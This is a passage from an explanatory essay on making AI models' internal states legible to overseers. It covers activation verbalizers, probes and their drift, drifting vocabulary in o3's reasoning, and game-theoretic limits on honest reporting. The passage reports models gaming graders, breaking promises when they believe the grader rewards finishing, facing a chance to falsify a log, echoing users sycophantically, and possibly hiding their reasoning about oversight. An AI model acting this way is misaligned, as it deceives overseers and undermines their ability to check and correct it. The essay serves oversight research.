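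Both tests concern what the model was doing, which can't be determined from the subject of the text alone. Performance on the misleading marks stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, while reconstruction kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld's view of the score and shows that researchers can test at least some characterizing claims without using the score.

Šekrst and Geld suggest an easy way to test a description's claim about the role a state plays. A researcher edits that part of the description and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the researcher marks the claim as unverified. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behavior changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also recommend that tools report identifying and characterizing claims separately, along with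 the error rate for claims that can be checked.

### Training with near misses

Denamganaï proposes adding to training what it currently lacks, which is rivals. The verbalizer would describe an activation, and a listener would use the description to score a true account and several false ones. The added loss is

*L* = max(0, *m* − *S*(true) + *S*(best rival))

where *S* is the listener's score and *m* is the margin by which the true account has to win. With a margin of 0.10, scores of 0.80 for the true account and 0.79 for the best rival give a loss of 0.09. Scores of 0.85 and 0.70 give no loss.

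This would also avoid a problem with rewarding truth alone, which is that a description can be true but vague. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, and when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training, their descriptions did become vague. A vague description can't help a listener reject a near miss, so it would get no reward here.

Denamganaï hasn't trained a verbalizer this way. Encouragingly, a small probe on the reconstructor's output could tell original descriptions from superficially altered ones 90 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the usual score. The output may therefore contain information that the score misses, but the probe hasn't been tested on rival descriptions with a single false claim.

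The harder problem is labeling the rivals. A judge can check claims about the text by reading it, but the judge in Bazzani and Mossing's training had no way to check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalized them. Denamganaï suggests steering the model into two different states while it reads the same conversation. A listener with only the conversation could then only guess which state was which, so one that did better than chance would have to be using the activation.

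When Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on, the verbalizer raised its reward by merging and rearranging sentences, and the claim-by-claim audit found no improvement. Having a judge pick the best of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 75 to 69 percent. An independent reconstructor would remove the advantage of a private code, but a description could still succeed by getting only the general subject right.

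### Training the model to stay readable

Dingeto's own remedy, called RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. Developers choose some content in advance, such as a list of words. While the model trains, simple linear predictors try to work out from its activations which of those words have recently appeared in the text. The model minimizes

*L* = *L*(text) + *w* · *L*(predictors)

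where the first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, the second is the predictors' error, and *w* sets how much the second counts. The model therefore has a reason to keep the chosen content where a simple probe can find it. The targets come from the text itself, so there is no description in which a code could form.

With RECAP, no private codes appeared in any of the five runs on template stories, and new verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly almost every time. The results on Pythia-160M, with 64 chosen words, were more mixed. Most of the figures below are the probability that a true case ranks above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

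| Pythia-160M | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe detects the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words the verbalizer states that are true | 6% | 44% |
| Probe tells the verbalizer's true claims from false ones | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| The same, after an adversary edits the description | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The adversary in the last row replaced a true word with the false word that hurt the reconstruction score least. The penalty was about 87 percent smaller than it would have been for a random false word. The score was therefore nearly useless for detecting the false word, but the probe reads the activation, which the adversary couldn't edit.

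The increase in prediction loss depends on how much content the developers choose. For 64 words, the loss rose by 0.010 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 1 percent less probability on average, a change too small to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 13 to 18 percent less probability, which is a serious drop for any developer. Developers also have to keep the predictors in any later training, or most of the benefit disappears.

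More than half of the RECAP verbalizer's statements were still false, and the reconstruction still depended on many false words. So the probe is more reliable than the verbalizer, which is better used to suggest what to check. But the probe had no advantage for words outside the chosen list.

Dingeto also warns that RECAP certifies only what an activation stores, which the model may not use. Replacing the activation barely changed Pythia's behavior, so the chosen content could be easy to read and still have little effect on the model's output. Developers also have to list the content beforehand, so the method can keep a familiar concept readable but can't reveal one that nobody has thought to name.

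## How could an agreed vocabulary drift or be gamed?

Suppose "brask" has passed every test: it rules out near misses, extends to new cases, responds to changes in the activation, and works for a second overseer. All of this evidence comes from one version of the model. Developers keep training their models, and each round can change the activations, how the model uses the word, or both, even if nobody intends it. A model could also come to use an agreed word falsely because false reports are rewarded, and overseers might not notice if they have stopped checking the word.

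### Activations move during training

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto fitted simple probes to small models and then kept training the models. Within 1,500 more steps, the probes' accuracy had fallen to near chance. The activations still contained the information, but arranged differently. A single linear transformation of the new activations restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases, and fitting it required about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels.

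The "calm" direction from the three-entry example, (2, 0, −1), shows how this can happen. It gave a calm passage with activation (3, 5, 1) a score of 5, and another passage with activation (0, 5, 2) a score of −2. Suppose further training swaps the first and third entries for every text. The same passages now produce (1, 5, 3) and (2, 5, 0), which score −1 and 4, so the probe labels the wrong passage calm. The model still separates the two as well as before. Anyone who compares old and new activations for the same texts can find and undo the swap without knowing which texts are calm. In Dingeto's models, undoing a pure rotation recovered about half of what the probes had lost, and the rest needed more complicated corrections.

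In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested larger models and the kinds of update that developers routinely make. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect four things, including harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models without changing the probes. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, only 1.9 percent of the probes became substantially worse at ranking true cases above false ones. The figure was 43 percent after fine-tuning with LoRA and 54 percent after LoRA on a quantized model. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusal least. Realignment without labels repaired all 111 probes that needed repair.

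A word tied to a direction therefore has to be linked to a direction again after fine-tuning. This realignment seems to take little work, but it recovers only the place where the old distinction can be read. It doesn't show that the model still uses that distinction, or that its use of "brask" still follows it, so the overseer would have to repeat the steering test on the new version. Realignment also can't help if the information is gone. In another of Dingeto's experiments, training made the activations more like their own reconstructions and erased some of their content, so that even freshly trained probes failed. Training a fresh probe can therefore distinguish a concept that has moved from one that has disappeared.

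A word that tracks something inside one model may not do so in another. In *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), Llama and Qwen models described their own processing at length. Both used words such as "loop" and "shimmer". In Llama, the frequency of "loop" tracked measurable properties of the activations, but in Qwen, the frequencies of "mirror" and "expand" did instead. The study didn't adjust its word counts for text length, so length may explain part of these correlations.

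### Words move too

Researchers first saw language drift in small networks that talked to each other. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to bargain in English. When both agents learned from the results, their messages diverged from human language, so the team let only one of them learn. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela had one network translate French into English and another translate that English into German. When they trained the pair only on the quality of the German, the German improved but the English got worse. Rewarding fluent English preserved the grammar but not all of the meaning. To protect the meaning, they also had to tie the English to pictures.

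Something similar may happen when a reasoning model writes for itself. Developers train such models by rewarding correct final answers, so the wording of the reasoning can change. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, includes extracts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Some passages repeat words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" with no obvious meaning. Others use ordinary words in a special sense, such as "watchers" for people who might check the model's work.

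*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of the strange words in models' reasoning. They could be an efficient shorthand, or a useless habit that training reinforced because it happened to occur near good reasoning. They could also be filler that breaks up repetitive thought, the result of a conflict between two learned habits, aimless drift, or deliberate concealment. Concealment fits the data poorly. When o3 answered science questions, it used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as ordinary text does, but in tests of alignment, where it would have had more to hide, it used the word 6,943 times as often. Deleting the words would help decide among the other explanations, because accuracy should fall a good deal if they are shorthand and hardly change if they are a useless habit.

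In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked several words less conspicuous than "marinade" through part of o3's training, before any safety training. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, then became more common and increasingly referred to something outside the scenario that might be monitoring or scoring the model. The same word therefore meant different things at different points in training, and finding such words took extensive reading by hand. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for nearly anything to do with safety or evaluation.

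The same work raises a problem for "brask", because all three of its proposed meanings assume that the model separates tests from ordinary use roughly as people do. But o3 used "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably, as it did "reward", "grade" and "score". When Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered it with a vector built from the contrast between evaluation and deployment, the effects were inconsistent, and sometimes steering in either direction removed the bad behavior. They took this as support for their view that the contrast was the wrong concept for this model. Perhaps the model's own concept was closer to "something may be scoring this". That concept would cover training, tests and monitored use, and none of the eight passages used to test "brask" would have revealed it.

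People disagree about how common such drift is. In *The unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn argues that most odd reasoning imitates the notes people write for themselves. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. Restoring the full words in one passage cut it from 92 tokens to 89, so the abbreviations weren't a more efficient language. A researcher who had worked on the o3 study replied that the claim was that meanings drift by default when training rewards only results, not that models invent languages from nothing. Another reply pointed out that no other developer's models, including some more capable ones, wrote anything as strange as o3 did.

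The evidence can't settle this, because developers seldom disclose whether they have also trained the reasoning to look normal. Readable reasoning could mean that no drift occurred or that something suppressed it. Even if only the milder claim is true, it is a problem for a shared vocabulary. A familiar word whose meaning has changed can mislead an overseer more than a page of "marinade", because it looks normal.

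A word can also drop out of use. In one test, o3 had the chance to falsify a log. Between a late stage of this training and the released model, reasoning about oversight fell from 55 percent of samples to 3 percent, and misbehavior fell from 95 percent to under 1 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still looking for a way to tell which.

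### Agreement that carries no evidence

Suppose an overseer proposes that "brask" means "this is a test", a definition she thinks has a 50 percent chance of being right, and the model agrees. Its agreement is weaker evidence the more often it accepts wrong definitions. If it accepts 95 percent of correct definitions and 20 percent of wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance that she is right to 83 percent. If it accepts 90 percent of wrong ones, the chance rises only to 51 percent.

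Models have often gone along with users' mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, tested assistants on poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. The assistants could name the real poets, but they often repeated the user's mistake. When users doubted a correct answer and asked Claude 1.3 if it was sure, it wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. These models are now very old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the poem results show that a model can adopt a person's term despite having information that the term is wrong.

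An overseer can test whether a model accepts any definition it is offered by proposing some she knows to be false. If it accepts "test", "known answer" and "exam format" for the same concept in separate copies of the conversation, its acceptance isn't evidence that any of them is right. Asking the model to sort passages before offering a definition is safer, because the model then has no definition to repeat.

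Echoing is a response to what an overseer has just said. A model can also adapt to what it has learned she will accept, which is harder to detect because its account may be accurate whenever she accepts accurate accounts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied this with the automated graders that score models in training. A model that aims for a high score behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards that behavior. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed the grader would reward.

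Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these roles. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though using that tool was the way to finish.

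| o3 before safety training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate *r* are ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), which allow fair comparison between rates near 50 percent and rates near 0 or 100 percent. On this scale the gap grew about sixfold. The later model was honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so an evaluator who made that preference obvious would have seen a fairly honest model.

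The team also gave the grader and other authorities opposing preferences about harmless points of coding style. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the model's tendency to follow the grader rose during training, while its choices between users, leadership and European law changed much less. The rise was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main tasks. To test the method, the researchers built three models that each favored a known authority. The method correctly identified the models that favored the grader and the leadership, but on three of four tasks it failed to identify the one that favored users.

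Højmark and colleagues used training documents instead of instructions because models can recognize what a question is testing. One model that saw the conflict in its prompt reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Asking a model whether its account of "brask" is meant to please would have the same problem. An overseer who approves some accounts and rejects others also acts as a grader, and if developers train the model on her approval, it may learn her idea of "brask" in place of its own.

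### A reporter that says what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the general form of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video would look normal, but the system might still represent the theft internally. People therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

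People can train a reporter only on cases where they think they know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A direct translator finds what the system represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong, and the training data has no correct labels for those cases.

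Mistakes in the labels make training more likely to produce a reporter that predicts the overseers' opinion instead of translating the model's state. Suppose overseers label 1,000 passages as brask or not, and mistake 20 well-disguised tests for ordinary requests. If the model recognized all the tests, a reporter that perfectly translates its state matches only 980 of the labels, while one that predicts the overseers' opinion matches all 1,000. Training therefore favors the second reporter.

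Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider many ways to make training favor translation, and for each one they try to imagine a system on which it would fail.

| Proposal | Why it might favor translation | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give the people who label cases more time and AI assistance | They are fooled less often | The system may still know more than they do, and the reporter can simulate the better-informed people |
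| Penalize complicated reporters | Simulating a person seems complicated | The system may already contain a model of people, and its own concepts may be hard to translate |
| Penalize slow reporters | A translator can look up what the system has already worked out | In a large system, finding and translating the answer may take longer than imitating a person's rough guess |
| Require consistent answers to related questions | Errors tend to cause contradictions | A simulated person's beliefs can be consistent and wrong |

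These arguments are about the worst case, so a proposal that fails here might still work on real models. Experimental results are mixed. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used no human labels. They searched the activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, as truth should. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many other features also meet this condition. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the method tended to find Alice's opinion instead of the right answer, a failure much like the human simulator.

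Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained small models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. The best probe, trained where the models answered truthfully, recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those it was trained on. However, the models had learned a single, simple trigger for their mistakes, which the researchers knew.

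The problem is closely related to naming because a direct translator needs words for what the system represents. If the system's concepts don't match ours, there may be no existing word that gives the right answer in every case. A good shared vocabulary would make translation easier, but it wouldn't guarantee that the reporter translates, because a simulator can learn to use new words exactly as the overseer does.

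### What talk can convey when interests differ

In Lewis's signaling game, the players want the same outcome. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes cheap talk between players whose interests can differ. In cheap talk, messages don't directly affect either player's payoff, and the receiver can't check them. The sender knows a number *m*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver hears a message and chooses a number. The receiver does best if that number equals *m*, but the sender does best if it equals *m* + *b*, where *b* measures how far their interests differ.

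For example, let *m* be the quality of a model's work and let *b* be 0.05, so that a slightly generous rating suits the model best. Exact reports can't last. If the overseer believed them, the model would do better by adding 0.05 to each, and once she expected this she would subtract it again. Crawford and Sobel showed that only a limited number of categories can survive, namely the largest whole number *N* for which

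2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With *b* at 0.05, *N* is 3. The words "poor", "fair" and "good" can then cover qualities from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The overseer responds to each word with the midpoint of its range, about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. For work of quality 0.13, on the boundary between "poor" and "fair", the model's preferred response is 0.18. Since 0.07 and 0.30 are equally far from that, the model gains nothing by calling the work "fair". The top category is four times as wide as the bottom one, so the overseer learns least from "good", which covers work in the range that the model has an incentive to exaggerate.

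If *b*, the gap between the sender's and receiver's interests, is 0.25 or more, the sender's messages carry no information. Even when the gap is small, there is always another stable outcome in which the sender's words mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. Under these assumptions, adding finer words to a vocabulary doesn't make reports more precise, because the conflict of interest limits how many distinctions the words can convey. A language model may not have stable interests or choose its messages strategically, but rewarding it for high ratings during training could have the same effect on its reports.

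### How often does an overseer have to check?

Checking changes the result because a false report can then cost something. Suppose a false report gains 1 if nobody checks it and costs 9 if somebody does, while an honest report gains and costs nothing. If overseers check a fraction *p* of reports, a false report is worth on average

(1 − *p*) × 1 − 9*p* = 1 − 10*p*

This is negative once *p* exceeds 0.1, so honesty pays if overseers check more than one report in ten.

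The calculation assumes that a check always reveals the truth. Suppose instead that it catches a fraction *q* of the false reports it examines and wrongly condemns a fraction *f* of the honest ones, at the same cost of 9. A false report is then worth 1 − 10*pq* and an honest one −9*pf*, so honesty pays only if

*p* × (10*q* − 9*f*) > 1

| Kind of check | False reports caught | Honest reports condemned | Share to check before honesty pays |
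|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | More than 10% |
| Right 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | More than 42% |
| Right 55% of the time | 55% | 45% | More than 69% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | No share is enough |
| Accepts whatever fits the agreed vocabulary | 0% | 0% | No share is enough |

The last row shows the danger for a shared vocabulary. Suppose "brask" has come to mean "the overseer would recognize this as a test", and the model calls a well-disguised test "not brask". The overseer could ask the model for its reasons, ask a colleague who learned the word from the same examples, or read the passage herself. None of these checks would catch the error, however many reports she checked, because they depend on the same mistaken idea of the word as the report does. A useful check has to draw on something else, such as the activations or a situation in which researchers have arranged the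 true answer.

Rewards like these also encourage honesty where a model expects checks, but they don't make it honest in general. The late version of o3 kept its promises mostly when it believed the grader wanted it to.

### Does internal evidence make a false account harder to sustain?

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. There is still reason for optimism, because a model's overseer has evidence that nobody has about a human witness. Kim and colleagues compare overseeing a model to an interrogation in which the questioner can immediately check each claim against physical evidence. They add that even without such evidence, a long conversation makes a false account harder to maintain, because each new answer has to fit all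 the earlier ones.

Several independent checks are likely to expose a false account even if each one is weak. If each has a 30 percent chance of exposing it, the account has a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of surviving five checks and a 3 percent chance of surviving ten. A model may be able to adjust its words to what the overseer believes, but its account would also have to match probes, steering results and descriptions of its activations, none of which it has seen.

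Internal evidence has already revealed information that models did not put into words. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the grader representation changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

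But a probe is only as good as its labels. An overseer who trains one on passages that she has sorted herself may get a probe for what she would believe, just as she may get a reporter that simulates her. Internal checks can also miss a great deal. When Dingeto used probes to monitor a verbalizer's claims about template stories, every claim the probes flagged was false, but they caught only 27 of 733, because most of the relevant content was too hard to read from an ordinary model's activations. (Training the model to stay readable largely solved this, for the chosen content.)

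Developers can weaken the evidence by training on it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company put no direct training pressure on those models' written reasoning, because models under such pressure could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya have the same worry about probes. An overseer who wants independent evidence about "brask" would have to keep some probes and test passages out of training, and replace or realign the probes each time the model changes.
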